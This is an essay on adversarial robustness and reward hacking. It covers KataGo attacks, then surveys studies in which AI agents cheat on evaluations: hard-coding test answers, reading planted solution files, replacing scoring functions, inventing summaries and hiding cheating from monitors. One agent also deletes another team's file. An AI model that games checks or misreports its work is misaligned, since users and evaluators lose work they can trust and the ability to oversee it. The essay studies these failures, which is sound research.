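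Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the programs meets even the weakest version of human-robustness, because an amateur could make the right defensive decisions "virtually 100% of the time". In the main cyclic attacks, the amateur only has to capture the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The small group has few liberties and cannot escape. In the separately trained attack, KataGo fills the last spare liberty of its own ring when it could capture one of several exposed enemy stones instead.

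In the gift attack, KataGo gives the adversary two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses this to rescue a group that had seemed dead. An amateur could avoid this by not offering the stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would not benefit KataGo even if the rule didn't apply.

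In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer suggests why the program makes these mistakes. Rings are rare in KataGo's games against itself, and what it learns from other large fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. The shape in the gift attack does occur in ordinary games, but the rule against repetition almost never matters there. The network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule changes, so it has probably learned to treat the shape as harmless.

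The claim about amateurs rests on an analysis of the positions, which is convincing because the right moves are so simple. People can also carry out some of the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, used the larger cyclic attack to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt, without computer help during the game. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, but failed repeatedly with the gift attack at 256 and 512 visits.

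Later programs use different networks, but stronger ordinary play doesn't establish that they are robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a network combining convolutions with a transformer beats a convolutional network of similar size and is more robust to cyclic positions, though still vulnerable. KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a post by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but a fair test of robustness would need an adversary trained against them.

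In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. According to Guancha (观察者网), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game by playing safely and protecting territory, which doesn't resemble a cyclic attack. The match is a better guide to KataGo's ordinary strength than to its human-robustness, which depends on whether an ordinary player could improve on its decisions.

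### Applying the criterion to reward hacking

Tseng and colleagues don't apply their definition of human-robustness to agents that exploit a faulty reward. The argument that such agents fail it is an inference from that definition. It requires choosing how to measure the outcome, which isn't necessary in Go.

We should measure the outcome by the intended objective rather than the proxy reward. Tseng and colleagues want to know whether a system will fail people in ways that a person would not, and a high score for unwanted behaviour doesn't help people who wanted something else. If we used the proxy reward, a successful exploit couldn't count as a failure. The person who takes over would probably earn less proxy reward, so the agent would pass.

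Let G_S be the total true reward in a run if the agent carries on alone, and G_H(t) the total if a person takes over at time t. The agent fails if there is some t for which

P(G_H(t) − G_S ≥ δ) ≥ q

and the person gets the better result on purpose. Here δ is the smallest improvement that we count as substantial, and q is how often the person must achieve it.

For CoastRunners, let the true reward be 1 for finishing the race and 0 for not finishing. The environment is the ordinary game, and H is someone who can steer the boat and knows that it is in a race. The observer hands H the controls as the boat enters the lagoon, while there is still time to finish. Left alone, the agent circles and gets a true reward of 0 despite its high game score. H steers back to the course and, barring an accident, gets 1. If we set δ at 1 and q at 0.9, the agent fails as long as nine in ten such people would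 finish.

The gridworld version of the boat race is an even clearer case, because driving laps earns as much proxy reward as stepping back and forth. The person can therefore drive laps without giving up any proxy reward.

A defender of the agent can object that H knows what a race is, while the agent had only the points to learn from. This is true, and it explains why an agent can fail the test without being to blame. Unlike the lava-world agents, the boat had nothing in its reward that pushed it towards better behaviour. But someone who relies on an agent needs to know whether it will do the job, even if it had no fair chance to learn what the job was. Human-robustness measures this. It doesn't settle whether the designers should change the reward, the grader or the way the agent learns.

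The objection is weaker for language models. A model that hard-codes the answers to its sorting tests was almost certainly trained on correct sorting code. Any competent programmer who took over the task would write code that sorts, and the model may well be able to do so too.

### What the compute criteria would measure

To apply training-compute robustness, we have to replace "beats π" with "causes π to exploit its reward". The compute required is close to zero for the CoastRunners boat, because it circles in the ordinary game without anyone training an adversary. The measure is more informative for an agent that usually does its tasks honestly. We could train a second model to write tasks that make the agent cheat, and record how much compute the training takes before the agent cheats on most of them.

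A test of how much training an agent needs before it finds a flaw in its grader would instead measure the grader's training-compute robustness, with the agent as the adversary.

We could test an agent's inference-compute robustness by increasing its search or reasoning and plotting the true reward. If the true reward rises, the agent is using the extra compute to correct its mistakes, as KataGo does against some attacks. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the agent is using it to find better exploits. Pan and colleagues found this pattern when they made agents more capable in other ways, so it could plausibly occur here too.

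KataGo's users want it to win, so its search can only help it serve them better, at least in the long run. An agent with a faulty reward has no such guarantee, so its inference-compute robustness could be negative.

### Hard cases

The CoastRunners boat can be said to fail a test of adversarial robustness even though nobody was trying to make it fail, because the definition of human-robustness doesn't require an opponent. Tseng and colleagues also apply the definition to image classifiers, with natural photographs as the environment. The observer does the adversary's searching by picking the moment at which the system looks worst.

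The objection does show that the criterion adds little in this case, because the boat's average result, measured by finishing the race, is already terrible, and its worst case can't be better than its average. Human-robustness matters more for an agent whose average is excellent. Suppose a coding model solves 99 of 100 tasks properly, which is more than any programmer could manage, and fakes the last one. The observer would let the model do the first 99 tasks and hand only the last to a human, so the model would fail the criterion despite its superhuman average.

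Perhaps no person could do the last task either, but a person could still report that they hadn't managed it. Refraining from an exploit often takes much less skill than solving the task. Nobody could have summarised the missing article for which Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary, but almost anyone could have reported that the file was empty. Likewise, someone who couldn't solve the programming problem on which o3 replaced the scoring function would still know not to replace it.

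Whether an honest report of failure counts as a substantially better outcome than a fake solution depends on the true reward. If only solved tasks have value, both are worth 0, and the agent passes. But most users would prefer the report, because they might act on the fake solution or stop looking for a real one. The true reward therefore has to include the harm of misleading the user, or the criterion will miss many of the exploits that people worry about most.

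Some exploits may be too subtle for an ordinary person to recognise. Imagine an agent that designs a drug to pass every laboratory test through an effect that no chemist would suspect. A chemist who took over would have no reason to change the design, and so couldn't intentionally do better. The agent would pass the robustness test even if the drug was useless. Tseng and colleagues might accept this, since they expect a human-robust system to "only fail in ways humans would too". We could replace H with a leading expert, but an agent whose exploit fools the expert would still pass. Cases like this are better treated as failures of the grader.

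The definition is also difficult to apply in practice, because its observer knows the true outcome and real evaluators may not. In Go, anyone can count the final score. But if evaluators can't tell a good drug from a bad one, they can't tell whether the chemist would have improved on the agent's work, and they would learn very little from finding no failures.

People also game metrics. Employees, for example, may neglect work that their bonuses don't reward. If H would do the same in the agent's place, the agent is no worse than a person and passes the test. The result therefore depends on H's incentives, which the definition doesn't specify. In Go this hardly matters, because an amateur who takes over presumably wants to win.

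## Whether high scores survive when exploits count as failures

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 honestly, passes 25 by exploits and fails 15. If evaluators count the exploits as successes, it scores 85 percent. If they count them as failures, it scores 60 percent. If they drop those 25 runs, it has solved 60 of the remaining 75 tasks and scores 80 percent. A skilled person who solves 70 of the 100 tasks would outscore the agent only if exploits count as failures.

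### What each scoring rule assumes

The rules rest on different assumptions about the 25 exploited tasks. If the agent could have solved a share h of them honestly, its honest score would be 60 + 25h percent.

| Treatment of exploits | Score | Value of h that makes the score correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 85% | 1 |
| Count as failures | 60% | 0 |
| Drop the runs | 80% | 0.8 |

Dropping the exploited runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If agents mostly exploit the tasks they find hardest, 80 percent is too high.

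The best way to score exploits depends on what evaluators want to know. Someone who needs the work done should count exploits as failures, because a fake solution is no use to them. Human-robustness likewise depends on what the agent does, not on what it could have done. But for someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, this rule may give too low a figure, because a model that copied an answer may have been able to work it out.

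Evaluators can roughly estimate h by telling the agent not to cheat and running the tasks again. Kouremetis and colleagues had 22 models each attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes involved cheating. The average score was 41.5 percent with the 78 included and 26.1 percent without them. Under the sternest warning, honest solutions rose from 132 to 174. The extra 42 are a little over half of the 78, so h was very roughly a half, and the models' honest ability was about midway between the two scores.

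The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | Passes with no warning | Honest passes with no warning | Honest passes, standard warning | Honest passes, severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 2 | No valid run | 1 |

Counting exploits as failures would give Claude Opus 4.8 8 out of 23, although it solved 20 honestly when told to. Grok 4.20 seems to have needed its exploits. These counts are noisy, because each model tried each task only once per condition. The honest counts are also too low, because Kouremetis and colleagues treated a pass as cheated if the run contained any sign of cheating, even if the attempt yielded nothing and the model then solved the task itself.

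### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule mattered far more when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that a model should complete on half of its attempts. Length here means the time a human expert takes, not the time the model runs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. They know little about the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

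The model makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the chance of success to task length. On a logarithmic scale of length, we can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the time horizon. When t equals T, the chance of success is one half. For GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, T was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

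METR normally counts exploits as failures. To find exploits, it flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review these runs before changing any score.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

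| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, partly because it has too few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The figure of 270 hours therefore comes from extending the curve far past most of the data. Dropping the runs makes this worse, because it leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

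The formula shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.6. A model that passes 45 percent of 16-hour tasks then has a time horizon of about 11 hours. If counting its exploits as successes raised that pass rate to 85 percent, its time horizon would be about 290 hours, which is about 25 times as long even though the pass rate less than doubled.

The estimate of 11.3 hours falls within the range that METR can measure, but it's only right if METR caught the exploits and the model could not have done those tasks honestly. The confidence interval doesn't account for either doubt, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a scoring rule. Its upper bound can therefore be 40 hours even though dropping the runs with exploits, instead of counting them as failures, gives an estimate of 71 hours.

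GPT-5.6 Sol would rank below Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview if exploits count as failures and far above it if they count as successes. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

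GPT-5.4, which METR measured in April 2026, had a smaller gap between its two scores than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report credited to Smith, gives 5.7 hours when exploits count as failures and 13 hours when they count as successes. The second figure is about 2.3 times the first, compared with at least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were closer to the top of METR's range, where a few runs can move the curve a long way, so the larger ratio doesn't mean that it cheated ten times as often.

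METR had trouble measuring later models even apart from cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this judgment mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

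The full title of METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks. These help with the lack of data at the top of the range, but evaluators still have to decide what to do when a model cheats.

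### How evaluators find exploits

All three scoring rules depend on somebody spotting the exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a language model review the full record of each run, and its staff also check records by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates from 475 runs per model as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance.

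Simpler ways of detecting cheating did not work well. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their monitor missed signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages, and their average record had about 111. They added a keyword search and human review to catch what the monitor missed.

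### Looking for an answer that isn't there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for an existing answer even when there is none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, and each required a change that the project had later made. Gui removed later versions from each project's history, blocked internet access and let the models only read files and propose a solution. Nine models attempted each task three times.

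Nearly every model tried to find the published fix. The models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions in the project's history, then in parts of its storage that programmers rarely touch, and then elsewhere on the computer. Models made at least one such search on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for a file type, were among the easiest. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, made no search that Gui regarded as cheating.

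These results are good evidence that models look for shortcuts when a task is hard, but they're a poor guide to how often they do so. Gui deliberately chose difficult tasks and did not test any GPT or Gemini models. The definition of cheating is also broad. It includes looking through installed software, which Gui accepts was ordinary engineering in one task and may have been in others. Gui doesn't mention any instruction to the models not to look for the published fix.

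The study also shows why evaluators should separate attempted exploits from successful ones. In one run, a model tried several ways to find the fix, failed, and then worked out its own solution. If that solution was correct, the model solved the task without an exploit, and counting the run as a failure would understate its ability.

### Planting exploits on purpose

Evaluators can avoid judging each run if they know in advance what an exploit will look like. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder containing the reference solution and hidden tests inside each of 89 programming tasks. File-monitoring software recorded whenever an agent opened or changed those files. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced the method and applied it to text-based games.

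Roth and colleagues ran five models under five sets of instructions. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that a leak may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
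| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers can't forbid an exploit they don't know about. This warning roughly halved the exploit rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, but with only one run per task, the increase could be due to chance. Under the general warning, models accessed the files more often on harder tasks, which fits Gui's results and is a reason to distrust scores that simply drop the exploited runs.

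The rates without a warning probably include some innocent behaviour. A note in the folder explains that the files are there to check the benchmark but doesn't tell agents to keep out, though Roth and colleagues describe it as indicating that agents should not explore the folder. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. A user might be happy with that. Opening a file also doesn't prove that the model needed it to pass, so we can't work out from these rates how far the models' scores would fall.

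### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows much lower rates. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

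Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest cheating rate, 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

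Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a grader. According to Faisal, it also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. We would call this "task gaming" if the agent did what the request literally said but harmed the other team by doing so. The case is weaker evidence about whether the agent earns its test scores legitimately.

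### Whether the newest models have solved the problem

If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of its runs, counting those runs as failures instead of successes lowers its overall score by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a score far above human level would stay above it. The low rates also suggest that developers can limit cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and it thinks the details of training matter a great deal, so cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of greater capability.

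We can't conclude that OpenAI reduced cheating from METR's record rate to 0.8 percent in five months, because METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions. Roth and colleagues showed how much such differences can matter by running four of their models on two other evaluations of cheating. In one, the tests contradicted the task description, so a model could pass only by violating the description, and the models did this in 78 to 100 percent of tasks. In the other, they cheated at most 2 percent of the time. The models' ranking also changed, as GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four with the planted files but least often when the tests contradicted the description.

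A low average cheating rate can also hide frequent cheating on the tasks that matter most. The five longest tasks in METR's suite make up about 2 percent of the total. A model that cheated on all five and nowhere else would have a very low cheating rate, but METR would have no honest successes from which to judge its performance on long tasks. Since models cheat more on hard tasks, evaluators should report the cheating rate at each level of difficulty.

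METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. The detected rate would be low whether a model had stopped cheating or had started hiding it. This concern is strongest for methods that rely on a model's own account or its written reasoning. It's weaker for Roth and colleagues' file monitoring, which records access to the planted files regardless of what the model writes.

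### Exploits that nobody planted

File monitoring catches only the exploits its designers thought of. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their exploit rates as lower bounds, since an agent that ignores the planted folder and exploits another flaw counts as honest.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. The auditors asked three leading models to find exploits without seeing the code that checks the answers. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22 percent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark that Roth and colleagues used, they succeeded in 47 of 89 tasks. Some tasks had several independent exploits, so fixing one left others open.

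The audit measured what models can find when people ask them to cheat, so it doesn't show how often they would cheat unasked. A planted exploit could also overstate the problem, because a folder of answers is easier to find than a bug in the checking code, and a model may come across it while exploring for legitimate reasons. The two approaches work better together because audits show how many exploits are available, while planted files show how readily a model uses one it has found.

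Warnings may also change which exploits a model tries. As Kouremetis and colleagues made their instructions stricter, cheating became rarer but shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. An evaluator who monitored only web searches would have overestimated how well the warnings worked.

### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves better when it thinks it's being tested, it will cheat less in an evaluation than in ordinary use. The 2026 studies contain evidence that suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In one of Gui's runs, a model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and used that to guess where the answer might be. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and that model still cheated more than any other public model METR had tested.

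But these were tests of ability, where a model might reasonably expect a reward for passing. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave well. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model might still recognise the kind of situation it is in. To measure how much this changes its behaviour, evaluators would need to compare tests with real use. They could also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but AISI's results show that models often leave their reasons for cheating out of their written reasoning, so a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

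### Work that is hard to fake

Doubts about exploits matter less when anyone can check the result independently, and computer-checked mathematical proofs are the clearest example. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by reasoning, searching the internet or trying a million variations. If the formal statement matches the mathematical question and the checker works correctly, the theorem is proved. The three scoring rules then give the same result, because no exploit passes. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the question, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

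Software tests can be quick to run but easy to fake, because a model can pass them by hard-coding the answers. Evaluators can make faking harder by using tests the model hasn't seen. This suits tasks such as MirrorCode, in which agents recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, because anyone can run both programs on new inputs and compare the results. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

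Much superhuman performance is real and would remain if exploits counted as failures, but it is concentrated in particular kinds of work. METR found that agents were strongest where progress is easy to verify and significantly weaker where they needed strategic judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

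Future models may do better at such work, but their scores will be harder to trust. METR could reject the evaluations because its staff can recognise bad ones. If a model learns to produce research plans that only look good to the people judging them, nobody will mark those plans as exploits, and all three scoring rules will count them as legitimate successes.

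## Whether an agent that exploits its reward behaves coherently

An exploit rate doesn't show why an agent cheats. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and passes another 25 by exploits. It may have been trying to do what its users wanted and sometimes stopped. If so, the exploits make its behaviour incoherent, because they don't serve the objective that the rest of its behaviour seems to serve. Or it may have been trying to get a pass in all 85 cases, and honest work was the easiest way to get one in 60 of them. In that case the agent behaves coherently, with the score as its objective.

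We can't determine which account is right from a list of the 85 passes, since both kinds of agent would produce the same list. If the grader changed, an agent that serves its users and occasionally lapses should go on serving them most of the time, while an agent that pursues the score should do whatever the new grader rewards.

An agent can also exploit its reward without pursuing anything so general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. It may have learned to do this in training without reasoning about what its grader rewards. Conversely, a model that reasons about its grader may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

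### Steering towards an outcome

In one sense, an agent is coherent if it reliably steers towards some outcome even when something disturbs it. The CoastRunners boat showed some sign of this, since it kept hitting its targets despite repeatedly catching fire and crashing. A better test would be to start the boat elsewhere on the course, or move the targets, and see whether it still hit them.

This sense of coherence is hard to define exactly. We might naturally call an agent coherent if its choices are best according to some set of preferences. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that every agent meets this definition, because any choice is best for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. We could rule out preferences with too much indifference, but we would have to decide how much is too much.

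One reply is that exact ties almost never happen. If we draw the reward for each action at random from a continuous range, the chance that two different courses of action are equally good is zero. This removes the need for an arbitrary limit, but any policy is still optimal under a reward that penalises every action except the ones it takes.

A more promising definition asks how many reward functions a policy is optimal for. It compares two ways of producing a policy π:

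C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

For the numerator of C(π), we draw every reward at random between −1 and 1 and then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards (uniform reward sampling). For the denominator, we pick an action at random for each state. If C(π) is above 1, the policy is more typical of agents that maximise some reward than of agents whose policies are chosen at random.

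Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. This gives it four possible policies. If late rewards count almost as much as early ones, the best policy has the highest long-run average reward, and we can work out how often each policy is best.

| Policy | Chance with random actions | Chance with random rewards | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the left room and stay there | 25% | 35.4% | 1.42 |
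| Go to the right room and stay there | 25% | 35.4% | 1.42 |
| Keep moving between the rooms | 25% | 29.2% | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 25% | About 0% | About 0 |

The last policy is almost never optimal, because if staying in one room is better than staying in the other, an agent in the worse room should move. It is also the only one of the four policies that doesn't steer towards anything. If we carry an agent with the first policy into the right room, it goes back, but an agent with the last policy stays where we put it.

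Researchers tried a version of this definition on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones, and its most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Even these small environments allow more than a million policies each, so nobody can calculate C(π) directly for a language model.

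The definition doesn't depend on what the designers intended, so a boat that returns to the lagoon from anywhere on the course could be just as coherent as one that always heads for the finish line. Exploiting a reward doesn't make an agent incoherent in this sense, and a very good exploiter should be highly coherent.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Coherence can also mean that an agent does the same thing each time it faces the same task. Hägele and colleagues measure something close to this by splitting a model's error into squared bias and variance. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same error every time and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

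They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on software-repair tasks, questions about AI safety, and multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. They sampled at least 30 attempts per question in most tests, then sorted the questions by how long the models spent on them. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

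Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, separating those longer than the median from the shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

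Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They make an exception for bad goals that developers did train for and conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

### Why reward hacking counts as bias

To see why they treat reward hacking as bias, suppose that an agent exploits its reward in a fraction h of its runs on a task and achieves the intended objective in the rest. We score a run 1 if it achieves the objective and 0 if it doesn't, so the target is always 1. The average score is 1 − h, which is h below the target. Then

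squared bias = h²

variance = h(1 − h)

error = h² + h(1 − h) = h

error-incoherence = h(1 − h) / h = 1 − h

| Share of runs with an exploit | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

An agent that always exploits its reward is perfectly coherent by this measure, while one that does so in 3 percent of runs is 97 percent incoherent. The difference matters in practice because repeating a task helps with variance but not with bias. If each run ends in an answer and every exploit gives the same wrong answer, we can take the majority answer from five runs. That majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time when the agent exploits its reward in a quarter of runs, and about 90 percent of the time when it does so in three quarters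 of them.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The second part measures the fault in the reward. In our example, suppose the training reward is highest for a policy that always exploits it. That policy would score 0, so the second part is 0 − 1 = −1. The first part is (1 − h) − 0 = 1 − h, and the two add up to −h. For an agent that exploits its reward in only 3 percent of runs, the first part is 0.97, which almost cancels the fault in the reward. The agent does well because it hasn't learned to do what training rewards. As it gets better at earning reward, h approaches 1, the first part approaches 0, and its behaviour comes to reflect the whole fault in the reward.

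Hägele and colleagues expect that when a reward is badly specified, both the variance and the first part of the bias will shrink as models become more capable, so the error from the faulty reward will come to dominate. They didn't test this, because they believe their own tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind.

Their software-repair tasks couldn't have revealed one anyway, because the target is a pass on every unit test, and a hard-coded solution that passes them all has an error of zero. Detecting such a solution would require a better standard than the tests themselves, such as the hidden "gold" tests in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*.

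### What the measure leaves out

Much of the criticism of the study concerns the word "incoherence". The study's measure counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same wrong answer to every question, which Hägele and colleagues accept. It can also count a model that makes very few errors as highly incoherent if those errors are inconsistent, even though the model is excellent at pursuing its goal. In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary of the work to specify that the measure describes what a model's errors look like, not how many it makes.

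They also defended their argument that if a very capable model's remaining errors are mostly variance, whatever it does wrong in one run probably won't happen again in the next. This is better than facing a model that makes the same harmful choice every time. Critics pointed out that developers are working hard to make models coherent over long tasks. Hägele and colleagues replied that developers are trying to reduce total error, which doesn't particularly push the remaining error toward either bias or variance.

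This reply is reasonable for mistakes, but an exploit may be part of a successful plan. Consider an agent that tries to pass every task and finds a usable exploit in 3 percent of its runs because its search is partly random. Its error-incoherence is 97 percent when measured against the intended objective, but undefined when measured against the proxy reward, because by that standard it makes no errors.

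Error-incoherence also depends on how exploits are spread over tasks. Hägele and colleagues calculate it by adding up the variance on all questions and dividing by the total error. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks many times each and exploits its reward in 3 percent of all runs. If these runs are spread evenly over the tasks, its error-incoherence is 97 percent. If it always exploits the same three tasks and never the other 97, its error-incoherence is 0. We would expect the second pattern from an agent that pursues the score and knows which three graders it can fool, but a fixed habit that only those tasks trigger would look the same.

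Critics also worried about agents that deliberately hide their aims. Hägele and colleagues answered that such an agent would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want. This is true if the agent misbehaves in most runs of a task. But if it chooses to cheat in a random 3 percent of runs to avoid being noticed, the measure can't distinguish its strategy from accidents.

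Variance can also have several causes that need different remedies. A coding agent might hard-code a test's answers because it lost track of a request made thousands of words earlier, because it never looked up information it needed, or because it understood the request and cheated anyway. One proposed test is to repeat the original request just before the agent decides what to do. If the exploits stop, the agent had probably lost track of its task, and there is less reason to think it was pursuing the score.

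### Changing what a model thinks its grader rewards

To find out what a model is pursuing, we have to change the score and see whether the behaviour follows, much as we might move the targets in CoastRunners. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

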